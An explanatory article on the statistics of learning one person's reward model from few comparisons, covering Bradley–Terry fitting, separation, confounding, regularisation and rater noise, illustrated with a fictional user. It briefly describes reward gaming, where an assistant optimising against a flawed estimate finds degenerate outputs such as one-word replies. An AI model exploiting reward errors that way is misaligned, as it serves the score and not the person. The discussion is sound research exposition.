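# Statistical pitfalls of learning a reward model from one person's sparse feedback

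## What is a reward model of one person, and what does it learn from?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a number, how much people would like that response. Developers of language models (programs that generate text in answer to a prompt) use reward models because almost anyone can choose between two answers, but nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) described the approach as learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimising it with reinforcement learning, training in which a system tries outputs and shifts towards those that score well.

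They wrote of "the user", in the singular. Most developers since then have pooled the judgements of many people and fitted one shared reward model. An individual reward model scores responses as one particular person would, so two people who ask the same question can receive different answers. Such a model is hard to learn because one person rarely supplies more than a few dozen judgements, while a shared model can draw on many thousands.

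### From choices to a score

The usual raw material is the comparison, one recorded choice between two responses to the same prompt. To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how a person's liking for two responses produces a choice between them. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

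P(A preferred to B | prompt x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three points higher has a 95% chance. Fitting the model means looking for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the one that maximises the sum of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all comparisons.

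A fictional user, Mara, chose between a short and a long answer to each of ten different questions. She chose the short answer eight times and the long one twice. Suppose her reward depends only on length, and a short answer scores θ points more than a long one. The probability of her choices is then proportional to σ(θ)^8 × (1 − σ(θ))^2. This is largest when σ(θ) = 0.8, which gives θ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The fitted model predicts that Mara will choose the short answer 80% of the time.

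Real reward models use far more than length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the simplest form. A language model converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Estimating the weights is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. In LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries, so Mara's reward model would have 4,096 weights to estimate from ten choices.

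Under this formula, adding the same constant to the rewards of both responses does not change the predicted choice, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of the rewards. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the preferred response to one prompt scores 101 and the rejected one 100, while the scores on another prompt are 1 and 0. Both orderings are correct, but the rejected response to the first prompt outscores the preferred response to the second by 99 points. Rewards therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but software cannot compare them across prompts as satisfaction ratings unless the developers add a further constraint. *PerSPL* does this by pushing the average reward of each pair towards zero.

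### What the score is for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the person sees the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, but it multiplies the computation needed for every reply.

Developers can also apply the reward while the text is still growing. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in guided generation the software picks the next token v by adding the two models' opinions:

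score(v) = log π(v | prompt and text so far) + λ · r(prompt, text so far, v)

Here π is the probability that the language model assigns to the token, and λ sets how much the reward counts. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) see this as a key practical way to build personal assistants. They consider best-of-N too slow and retraining a language model for every user too expensive.

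That retraining is nevertheless the standard procedure for shared reward models. It adjusts the language model to maximise the expected reward minus τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where the KL term measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the version before training, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the model can drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The reward is then implicit in how much training has raised or lowered the probability of each response.

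### One function for everybody, or one for each person

Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, proved that when many people's judgments of the same pair of responses are pooled, a sufficiently flexible shared model reproduces the share of people who chose each response. If 70 people in 100 prefer the long answer to the short one, the long answer receives a reward about 0.85 higher, and an assistant that returns the top-scoring answer gives it to all 100. Mara is probably among the 30 who preferred the short one. This majority voting, as Li and colleagues call it, fails on style and opinion, though they accept that it may be reasonable for matters such as factual accuracy and safety, where people largely share the same preferences.

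*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how often a general sense of quality is enough to pick the answer that suits a particular person. It contains 2,830 pairs of competent answers in which only one met the specific requirements of the person who had asked. In the main test, existing reward models chose between the answers without any information about that person. Google's Gemini-3-Flash did best, but even in its strongest subject area it picked the right answer in only 75.94% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Some of its advantage over guessing may come from ordinary quality, since human raters also found the rejected answers a little less helpful (between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5, against about 4.9).

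Researchers have tried several ways to tailor the score to one person. The most direct is to fit a separate set of parameters to each person's comparisons alone, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) call individual reward modelling in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. Li and colleagues train one network for everybody, along with a short vector for each user that shifts the scores, and use a generic vector for users the network hasn't seen. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) share a few base reward functions across all users and estimate only the weights that combine them for each person. Another method leaves the parameters unchanged and puts some of the person's past choices in the prompt as examples. Dong and colleagues did this by retrieving the three most similar earlier comparisons.

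### Little data, of two kinds

Film recommendation systems had to work with little data about each person long before language models did. A streaming service can ask a subscriber for a star rating, which is explicit feedback, a judgement that a person deliberately gives. It can also log whether the subscriber finished the film, gave up after ten minutes or watched the sequel the next evening. This is implicit feedback, behaviour from which the service has to infer a judgement. For an assistant, Mara's ten choices are explicit, and so is a thumbs-up. Copying an answer, rephrasing the question and leaving the conversation are implicit. Explicit feedback takes attention, because the user has to read both responses before choosing. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort from the user, but it is harder to interpret.

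A film service faces a cold start when it must suggest something to a new subscriber who has no ratings or viewing history. It can begin with popular films and later use data from subscribers with similar histories.

Assistants start with similarly little feedback from each person. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, and when Xu and colleagues searched a published set of its conversations for active users, only 38 had left at least 25 comparisons for training. Experiments on new users therefore use few comparisons per person. Xu and colleagues allowed between 9 and 50, and Dong and colleagues tried 30, 100 and 300. Mara's ten are near the bottom of that range. In the papers by Xu and by Cai, an "unseen user" is someone absent from the training data who still supplies a few comparisons before the test, so the accuracy figures for such users do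 not cover a person's very first message.

### Why text is harder than films

A film catalogue is finite, and thousands of subscribers have seen the same titles. The service can therefore arrange its data in a table, with a row for each subscriber and a column for each film, and fill the gaps from similar rows. An assistant's responses don't fit such a table, because it writes each one afresh, usually to a prompt that nobody else has typed in the same words, and the response may never appear again. Liu and colleagues note that a reward model therefore has to estimate a function over every possible prompt and response, whereas classical comparison models estimate one score for each item in a fixed collection.

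An assistant also can't learn what one person likes by trying every possible response, because there are far too many to explore through one user's interactions. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) identify this as the sharpest difference from recommendation, and they conclude that a system has to learn from earlier users how to adapt to a new one.

### The people in the data, real and simulated

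Four datasets supply most of the evidence on individual reward models. Two record the judgements of real people and two simulate their users.

| Dataset | Whose preferences | What they judge | Comparisons per person in typical experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants, born in 75 countries | Chatbot answers to their own prompts | About 22 for users in training and 15 for newcomers (Rezk and colleagues) |
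| Reddit TL;DR | Hired labellers with recorded identities | Two summaries of the same Reddit post | 100 or 150 for users in training and 50 for newcomers (Xu and colleagues) |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users, each a weighted mix of ten reward models | Eight chatbot answers to each of 10,402 prompts | Unlimited in principle; 45 and 9 in one test (Xu and colleagues) |
| P-SOUPS | GPT-4, acting on a stated preference | Pairs of answers written to opposed preferences | Thousands; 53,000 samples for six simulated users (Dong and colleagues) |

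PRISM comes closest to ordinary use. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants to hold up to six conversations, some of them about values or controversial subjects. Up to four language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The ratings are stored as scores from 1 to 100 and are easy to convert into comparisons. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would not affect the ratings, so PRISM is poorly suited to finding a taste like Mara's.

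Some results reported for PRISM don't come from these people's judgements. Participants wrote their own prompts, so their judgements hardly overlap, but some methods need several users to judge the same pair. Rezk and colleagues report that the developers of one such method, PReF, used a version of PRISM in which GPT-4o-mini simulated the preferences, with exactly 50 users for every pair. That version has about 90,000 comparisons, while Rezk and colleagues extracted about 27,000 from the real conversations.

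The labellers behind Reddit TL;DR were also real people, but they were not a random sample of readers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the researchers kept labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and that labellers could discuss difficult cases in a shared chat room. Selecting labellers this way removes some of the disagreement that a model of one person would need. Dong and colleagues found that, among the five most active annotators, the majority verdict matched each person's choices between 81% and 87% of the time.

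The simulated datasets have the opposite problem. P-SOUPS, introduced in *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), uses three pairs of opposing preferences: answers for a primary-school pupil or a doctoral student, concise or very informative answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. GPT-4 chose between responses according to one stated preference at a time. By Dong and colleagues' count, the simulated users disagree about every pair of responses, which real people do not. Disagreement in PersonalLLM is spread more naturally, and Zollo and colleagues don't claim that the dataset depicts human behaviour faithfully. But each of its users is a weighted sum of the same reward functions, so a method that assumes this structure starts with an advantage it might not have with real people. The simulated users in both datasets are also perfectly consistent, unlike any human judge.

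### What can go wrong with ten choices

Suppose an assistant now acts on a reward model fitted to Mara's ten choices. If most of the short answers she picked also happened to contain a bulleted list, the model may have learned to reward lists. Mistaking a coincidence in a small sample for a person's taste in this way is called overfitting.

The estimate may also have been right at the time, and Mara has since changed. She made the choices on her phone between meetings, but by autumn she is studying for an exam and wants full explanations. This preference drift is hard to notice if the assistant has stopped showing her long answers, because she can no longer choose one.

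The remaining danger is gaming, where an assistant that searches for the highest score will find responses that exploit errors in the estimate. For example, if the fitted function gives a higher score for every word removed, a one-word reply will score highest whatever Mara asks.

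## Why does fitting one person's choices alone overfit?

Mara picked the short answer eight times out of ten, and the reward difference that best fits those choices, the maximum-likelihood estimate, is 1.39. If her tastes stayed the same and she answered ten new questions, she might well pick the short answer six or nine times, and the estimate would be 0.41 or 2.20.

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth because of this luck in sampling. For a single weight fitted to n comparisons, where the person picks one side with probability p, it is roughly

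SE = 1 / √(n · p(1 − p))

For Mara, the standard error is 1/√1.6, or 0.79. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.16 to 2.94. The logistic function converts those limits to probabilities of 46% and 95% that she chooses the shorter answer. Her ten choices are therefore compatible with anything from a slight liking for long answers to an almost complete aversion to them.

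### How much one choice can reveal

The term p(1 − p) is the Fisher information of one comparison, a measure of how precisely an observation lets us estimate the weight behind it. Information adds up across comparisons. Each of Mara's choices contributes 0.16, and the most any comparison can contribute is 0.25, when the person is equally likely to pick either side. A choice that is nearly certain in advance adds almost no information. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. The information also grows with the square of the difference between the two responses, so the most useful comparison shows a person two clearly different responses that they find hard to choose between.

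Because of the 1/4 ceiling, a standard error of 0.25 requires at least 64 comparisons. It requires 100 if the person picks the short answer 80% of the time, as Mara seems to, and even then the 95% interval for that rate runs from 71% to 87%. PRISM has about 22 comparisons per person, well short of either number.

Finding the direction of a strong taste is easier than finding its size. If Mara's true rate is 80%, the majority of seven choices will match her preference about 97% of the time. But for someone who picks the short answer only 55% of the time, a majority vote needs about 270 comparisons to be right 95% of the time. A bound proved in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) implies that any method needs at least 81 comparisons to be that accurate.

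### When every choice agrees

Suppose Mara had picked the short answer all ten times. The probability of her choices is then σ(θ)^10, which is 62% at θ = 3, 94% at θ = 5 and 99.95% at θ = 10. This probability keeps rising as θ grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite, and the fitted model predicts that she will never choose a long answer. Yet someone who picks the short answer 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of picking it ten times out of ten.

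Statisticians call this separation. It occurs in logistic regression whenever some weighted sum of the features sorts every observed outcome correctly, because scaling up all the weights then always improves the fit. Fitting programs stop at arbitrary large weights, and according to *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, the results can differ considerably between programs.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) cites a condition that Ford published in 1957. The model's estimates are finite only if there is no way to split the items into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them. If each of an assistant's responses had its own score, they would not meet this condition, because most responses appear in only one comparison and the winner never loses. Reward models avoid the problem by scoring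 features that recur across responses, such as length.

Separation can also occur in large samples. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019), in *Bring More Data!*, describe a study of 4,132 colonoscopy patients in which the procedure succeeded for everyone in the smallest treatment group, which made the estimate for that treatment infinite. The estimate became finite when the study reached 5,000 patients and the group had its first failure.

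### More weights than choices

With one feature, separation requires all ten choices to agree, but with many features it can easily happen by chance. If Mara chose by tossing a coin, the probability that some set of weights would explain all ten choices perfectly is 0.2% with one feature, 9% with three, 50% with five, 98% with eight and 100% with ten or more. A model with LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features would therefore fit her coin tosses perfectly.

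These figures follow from a theorem by Thomas Cover, which puts the threshold at two observations per weight. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) extended it to outcomes that depend on the features, assuming the features are normally distributed. That dependence makes the outcomes easier to separate, so more observations are needed. With 4,096 weights, one person would have to make more than 8,192 comparisons just to get a finite estimate.

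Estimating the weights accurately takes even more comparisons. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show that the error of a linear reward model is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n the number of comparisons (leaving out a term for the desired confidence). Keeping this bound constant therefore requires n to grow in proportion to d. With 4,096 weights, matching the modest precision of Mara's single weight would take about 41,000 comparisons. This count is pessimistic, because the answers a person sees may differ mainly in a few respects, in which case far fewer weights matter. But the bound covers only the kinds of difference that appear in the data. Ten comparisons can span at most ten dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional space, and the Fisher information is zero in the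 remaining dimensions.

The extra weights fit noise. Mara picked two long answers, perhaps because she was curious about those subjects. A model with one weight can't fit these exceptions, but a model with thousands will fit them using something the two answers share and the rejected ones lack, such as the name of a city. It will then reward place names in later answers.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe personalisation as a trade-off between the bias of a shared model and the variance from using less data per person. In their analysis, everyone's comparisons help estimate the features people share, but the error in one person's weights shrinks only as that person makes more choices.

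Neural reward models can change the features as well as the weights, so they have even more freedom to fit noise. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) note in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that even shared reward models, which are trained on much larger datasets, can begin to predict unseen choices worse after one pass through the training data. Cai and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a person's parameters from scratch on a few examples.

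### Two explanations for the same choices

Suppose the short answer in each of Mara's ten comparisons was also the informal one. Her reward now has two weights, *a* for being short and *b* for being informal, and the difference in reward between the two answers is always *a* + *b*. The best fit is any pair of weights that adds up to 1.39. She may care only about length, only about tone, or equally about both.

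All of these explanations fit her choices equally well, and they make the same predictions for every new pair in which the shorter answer is also the more informal one. Their predictions differ when the shorter answer is the more formal one. If Mara must choose between a short formal answer and a long informal one, the chance that she picks the short answer is 80% under the length explanation, 20% under the tone explanation, and 50% under an even split.

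This confounding is separate from variance. A thousand more comparisons of the same kind would cut the standard error of *a* + *b* to about 0.08 but leave *a* − *b* undetermined. A few comparisons between short formal and long informal answers would help far more.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from robotics. A person who wants a box big enough for toys always sees a large red box beside a small blue one. A reward model can fit every choice using colour alone, and may then score a small red box above a large blue one. The paper proposes asking for a short reason with each choice. Training splits the model's internal description of each option into a part that matches the stated reason and a remainder, and pushes the model to use the matching part to account for the choice. In simulated robot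 tasks, this made the reward model up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when the misleading pattern changed. If Mara knows her own reasons, adding "because it's shorter" to a choice would resolve an ambiguity that a thousand more choices could not.

Conversations with an assistant naturally produce confounded features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that questions about work tend to get formal answers, so topic and tone are correlated. Users also write their own prompts. A medical expert, for example, asks about niche subjects, gets answers full of jargon and likes them. A model that pools such data with everyone else's may learn to reward jargon in general. When features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, their separate effects can be learned in principle, but only with a lot of data.

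### A strong taste or a decisive person

Besides leaving the absolute level of the rewards open, comparisons fail to fix their scale. Suppose a person's choices follow

P(short preferred) = σ(β · Δ)

where Δ is how much better they find the short answer and β is how decisively they act on the difference. Mara's 80% fits a difference of 1.39 with β = 1. It fits equally well if the difference is twice as large and she chooses half as decisively, perhaps because she is reading on her phone between meetings. Xing shows that the Fisher information matrix for Δ and β together has rank one, which means that the choices determine only their product.

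If β is the same for every choice, the ranking of responses is still correct, and best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking. Guided generation also depends on the size of the reward, so with the same λ, a person who chooses carelessly gets weaker personalisation than someone with identical tastes who chooses carefully.

A β that changes from one comparison to the next can make the fitted ranking wrong. In an example adapted from Xing, Mara would on reflection rate answer A above B, and B above C. C's fault is obvious next to B, so she picks B over C 88% of the time, but she picks A over B, and A over C, only 60% of the time. Although she usually picks the better answer in every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B above A, because it can only account for the 88% by giving B a high score. More choices of this kind would not correct the error. Xing found slightly more of these conflicting patterns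 in Chatbot Arena votes than chance would produce, though pooling different voters and prompts can also create them.

### Ten choices about a few subjects

All ten of Mara's questions may have been about her work, and she may prefer different lengths for other tasks. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a person who wants summaries to be more concise than creative writing. A model that allows for such differences needs a separate weight for each kind of task, and it has to estimate all of those weights from Mara's ten choices.

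*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) provides evidence that such differences matter. Response length had the strongest association with ratings, but its weight rose with the length of the prompt and in conversations about controversial topics. Weights fitted to the first turn of a conversation correctly predicted people's preferences in only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs from later turns, compared with 50% for guessing. The later pairs were hard to predict partly because they came from a single language model, so the two responses in each pair were probably similar.

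Uneven coverage can also bring separation back. In their 2024 paper, Zhu and colleagues imagine three responses, the first truly one point better than the other two. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between the first and second, but only one between the first and third. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison, in which case maximum likelihood scores it infinitely far above the first. An assistant that picks the highest-scoring response would then return the wrong answer despite 1,001 comparisons.

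### Penalties and other simple remedies

The usual defence against overfitting is an L2 penalty, also called ridge regression. The fit maximises the log-probability of the choices minus (λ/2)·θ² for every weight θ. (This λ is unrelated to the one in guided generation.) The penalty grows with the size of the weights, so the estimate stays finite even when every choice agrees. Firth's correction is a milder alternative, which for a single weight like Mara's amounts to adding half a choice to each side.

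| Method | Predicted chance of choosing short after 8 of 10 | After 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 80% | 100% |
| Firth's correction | 77% | 95% |
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.5 | 75% | 89% |
| L2 penalty, λ = 2 | 66% | 76% |

Cross-validation, the standard way to choose the penalty strength λ, is unreliable on small samples. It hides some of the data, fits the model to the rest and keeps the λ that best predicts the hidden part. If Mara chose the short answer ten times out of ten, every hidden choice is also a short one, so cross-validation always picks the weakest penalty available, which lets the estimate grow almost without limit. Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *To tune or not to tune*, simulated 500 datasets of 100 observations each. Cross-validation picked the smallest available λ in 42% of them and the largest in 38%. Fixing the penalty in advance gave much more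 stable results. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, also warn that small samples leave the right amount of shrinkage uncertain.

Early stopping ends training before the weights grow large. With weights starting at zero and a typical step size (0.1 on the summed log-probability), three steps on Mara's ten unanimous choices give a prediction of 76%, about the same as with the stronger penalty in the table. A hundred steps give 99%. Early stopping therefore works much like a penalty, and someone still has to choose the number of steps.

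Using fewer weights reduces the variance directly, but a model that scores only length cannot capture Mara's dislike of jargon. Another method, from Zhu and colleagues' paper on data smoothing, gradually replaces each recorded choice with the model's own predicted probability. In the simple case they analyse, the model learns from pairs that people have compared often, and the rest have little effect. That suits a big shared dataset better than one person's record, where nearly every pair appears once.

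None of these methods resolves confounding. If short and informal always coincide in Mara's ten choices, an L2 penalty gives the two features equal weight, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares for a given total. The model therefore predicts a 50% chance that she would choose a short formal answer over a long informal one, although her choices provide no evidence for that figure.

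An L2 penalty is also an assumption about people. It is mathematically identical to a normal prior, a distribution of plausible weights chosen before seeing the data, with mean zero and variance 1/λ. Setting λ = 2 assumes that 95% of people choose the short answer between 20% and 80% of the time, and that the typical person is indifferent. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) bounds the error in one user's penalised weights by the inverse of the sum of the Fisher information and λ. Where the user's choices carry no information, only λ is left in that sum, so the prior alone determines the estimate for most of the 4,096 weights.

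Indifference may be a tolerable starting guess for length, but it is a bad one for many other features. Suppose a new user has twice chosen an accurate answer over an inaccurate one. With λ = 2, the fitted model gives only a 60% chance that they will do so again. That is probably too low, because almost everyone prefers accurate answers. Centring the penalty on what most people want would fix this, but we cannot learn what most people want from one person's choices.

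## How consistent are one person's judgements?

Mara chose the long answer in two of her ten comparisons. She may have wanted a long answer to those two questions, or she may have slipped, perhaps by skimming. We can't tell which from her ten choices, but we could find out by asking her the same questions again. If she meant every choice, she would repeat all ten. If she always prefers the short answer but picks the wrong one a fifth of the time, she would repeat 68% of her choices on average, because she would pick the short answer both times in 64% of comparisons and the long answer both times in 4%.

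### Answers written with and without a person's memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes such a repeat, in which people judged answers to their own questions. Participants, recruited through the paid-study site Prolific, each ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to extract a personal profile and a list of recent queries, then added events from the past month. For each query, software retrieved nine of these memories, and GPT-5.2, Gemini-3.1-Pro or Claude-Opus-5 wrote one answer with them and one without. Participants compared the two unlabelled answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" as the midpoint. After removing careless work, the researchers kept 821 judgements from 87 people.

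Personalised answers had no clear advantage. When the model was told to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without them in 41.9%. The rest were ties. When the model was told to bring in personal details whenever possible, people preferred the answer with memories in 34.6% of comparisons. These percentages don't describe everyday queries, because the researchers had a language model select the pairs in which memories made the most difference.

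Automatic judges greatly overestimated how often people prefer personalised answers. In the 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memories 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, which was given the same memories and asked to predict the person's choice, picked it 67.2% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, picked it 81.1% of the time, but only 19.6% when the researchers removed the memories. A developer who used these judges in place of people could end up with an assistant that brings up personal details more often than users like.

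### The repeat after three days

Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times.

| First choice | Same answer preferred again | 95% interval | Accuracy ceiling (derived below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 41–74% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 60–84% | 85% |
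| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 57–77% | 80% |

The sample is too small to show that strong preferences are more stable, because the 95% interval for the 15-point gap runs from −7 to 37. The intervals treat the 75 comparisons as independent, although they come from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. An answer of "about the same" on the second occasion counted as a disagreement, so some of the 24 disagreements may be ties rather than reversals.

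### How accurate could a model be?

Suppose a person has a stable preference in every pair and picks the preferred answer with probability q, independently each time. Two choices agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

a = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For a = 0.68, q is 0.8. A model that predicted this person's preferences perfectly would still match only 80% of their recorded choices, because the other 20% contradict those preferences. This maximum is higher than the 68% agreement because an error in either of two choices can make a repeat disagree, whereas a prediction is compared with a single choice.

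The formula assumes that the preference did not change in the three days and that the person made a fresh judgement each time. Someone who remembers an earlier choice and repeats it will look more reliable than they are. The formula also assumes only two possible responses. If half of the 24 failures were ties, people would have agreed with themselves in 51 of the 63 pairs where they took a side both times, and the ceiling for those pairs would be 89%.

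People are also likely to make mistakes more often on some pairs than on others, which lowers the ceiling. Suppose someone picks the preferred answer 90% of the time in half of the pairs and 64% of the time in the rest. Their repeats still agree 68% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is 77%. In the extreme case, they are certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the others, so no model can beat 68%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses a similar model for paid annotators, in which a person either judges a pair properly or labels it at random. Agreement of 68% could therefore mean a ceiling anywhere from 68% to 80%. Allowing for the sampling error in 75 repeats widens that range to 57% to 87%.

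The researchers' own reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people absent from its training data. The ceiling for strong preferences is between 74% and 85%, so a better model might gain 1 to 12 points. The researchers compare their model's accuracy with the 73.9% repeat agreement for such preferences, which may understate the possible gain.

Slips also make a person's taste harder to learn. With q = 0.8, a weak taste shows up in the recorded choices at only 60% of its real size. Detecting it takes 1/(2a − 1), or about 2.8, times as many comparisons as it would without slips.

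### The magic barrier in film ratings

Film recommendation researchers faced this limit much earlier. In *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, Bellogín, Said and de Vries trace it to an email-based film service that Hill and colleagues described in 1995. Hill's group argued that predictions could correlate with people's ratings no better than the square root of the correlation between two rounds of ratings by the same people. The formula above applies the same rule to choices between two answers. Herlocker and colleagues later called the limit the "magic barrier".

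Xavier Amatriain and colleagues measured the noise in 2009 by asking people to rate films they had already rated. The root-mean-square error (RMSE, a typical gap that gives extra weight to large ones) between a person's own ratings ranged from 0.557 to 0.816 stars. Both ratings contain noise, so a perfect prediction's RMSE against a single rating would be smaller by a factor of √2, or 0.39 to 0.58 stars.

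In *Users and Noise*, Said, Jain and colleagues (2012) defined the barrier mathematically as the standard deviation of the noise in people's ratings. They tested it on Moviepilot, a commercial film site, where 306 users gave 6,299 second opinions. However, Bellogín and colleagues' formula for estimating the barrier uses the raw difference between two ratings. If both ratings are equally noisy, the estimate is about 41% too high, and developers may stop improving a system too early.

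Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, repeated the measurement with 67 people, who rated five film trailers five times each, with other trailers in between as distractions. Only 35% rated consistently, and 15% used three or more different ratings. They estimated the barrier at 0.733 stars, using only the 213 cases in which a person's ratings of a trailer varied. Including the 122 constant cases would lower the estimate to about 0.58.

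Their main criticism of earlier work is that the barrier is itself uncertain, because it would change if people rated the films again. When they compared three recommenders on successive rounds of ratings from the same users, the ranking changed from round to round. They also used the noise from their experiment to estimate a barrier of 0.669 for the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. The winning entry's error of 0.857 was well above that estimate, which assumes that Netflix subscribers are about as inconsistent as 67 people watching trailers.

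*Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* objects that researchers usually test their methods by accuracy on stored ratings, while commercial services care about what people buy. Accuracy can be similarly misleading for reward models, because many inconsistent choices are between two answers that the person likes about equally, and a wrong guess there does the user little harm.

### Why people change their answers

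The ceiling is based on the assumption that every inconsistency is a random slip, which averages out over many comparisons. But some causes are systematic, and a model of one person may learn them as tastes. Someone who always picks the answer on the left will make the same choice whenever a comparison is repeated in the same order, so they will look perfectly reliable. A model given the order can predict all their choices without learning which answers they like.

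Evidence of order effects is mixed. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no tendency among human annotators to choose the first or second response. GPT-5.2, as the judge in the memory experiment, picked the same answer in both orders for only 77.7% of pairs. Developers should still randomise the order, because doing so takes no extra effort from the user.

Wording can matter more. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. People who rated inconsistently also tended to give lower harm ratings, so the errors leaned in one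 direction. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) makes use of this sensitivity, training people and rewording questions to bring their choices closer to the model of preference that the software assumes. The resulting data are easier to fit, but they partly reflect preferences that the interface created.

Sometimes a person may have no settled preference to measure. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant had rated an identical response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no real opinion. For example, one participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified another 14 cases as preferences formed while answering. In one of these, a participant rated a neutral reply about whether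 Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The researchers selected cases with large gaps, so these proportions describe the kinds of inconsistency, not how common it is. To classify the cases, they also had to judge whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about. Participants rated several replies together, so the greeting may have scored 10 beside better replies and 100 beside worse ones.

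Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. But a person with no opinion can choose A just as often by chance in a small sample, and a model fitted to those choices alone would overfit.

### Which extra questions are worth a person's time?

Asking Mara the same question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance of recording her real preference from 80% to 90%. But three different questions are at least as informative for learning how much she likes short answers, and they cover more subjects. In *Rate it again*, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) found that asking people to re-rate a film can sometimes improve recommendations more than asking about a new one. That finding doesn't transfer easily to assistants, because an assistant may never give the same answer again.

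Repeats are more useful for measuring noise. Estimating one person's agreement rate to within 10 points would take about 84 repeats, which is more than most people would tolerate, but a developer could ask many users for two or three each and estimate a typical rate. Bellogín and colleagues tried to identify inconsistent users without any repeats, by checking whether a person gave similar ratings to films with similar features. The best version of this measure correlated at −0.46 with a person's measured noise. The plain spread of a person's ratings did almost as well, at −0.43, so the measure may partly identify people who use only a narrow part of the scale.

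Strength of preference is easy to collect, since clicking "much better" takes no more effort than clicking "better". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used HelpSteer3, a public set of comparisons, to test whether strong judgements by some annotators predict agreement from another annotator. The results support using strength labels, but don't show that the steps on the scale are equally large. The labels also can't separate a large difference in liking (Δ) from a decisive way of choosing (β).

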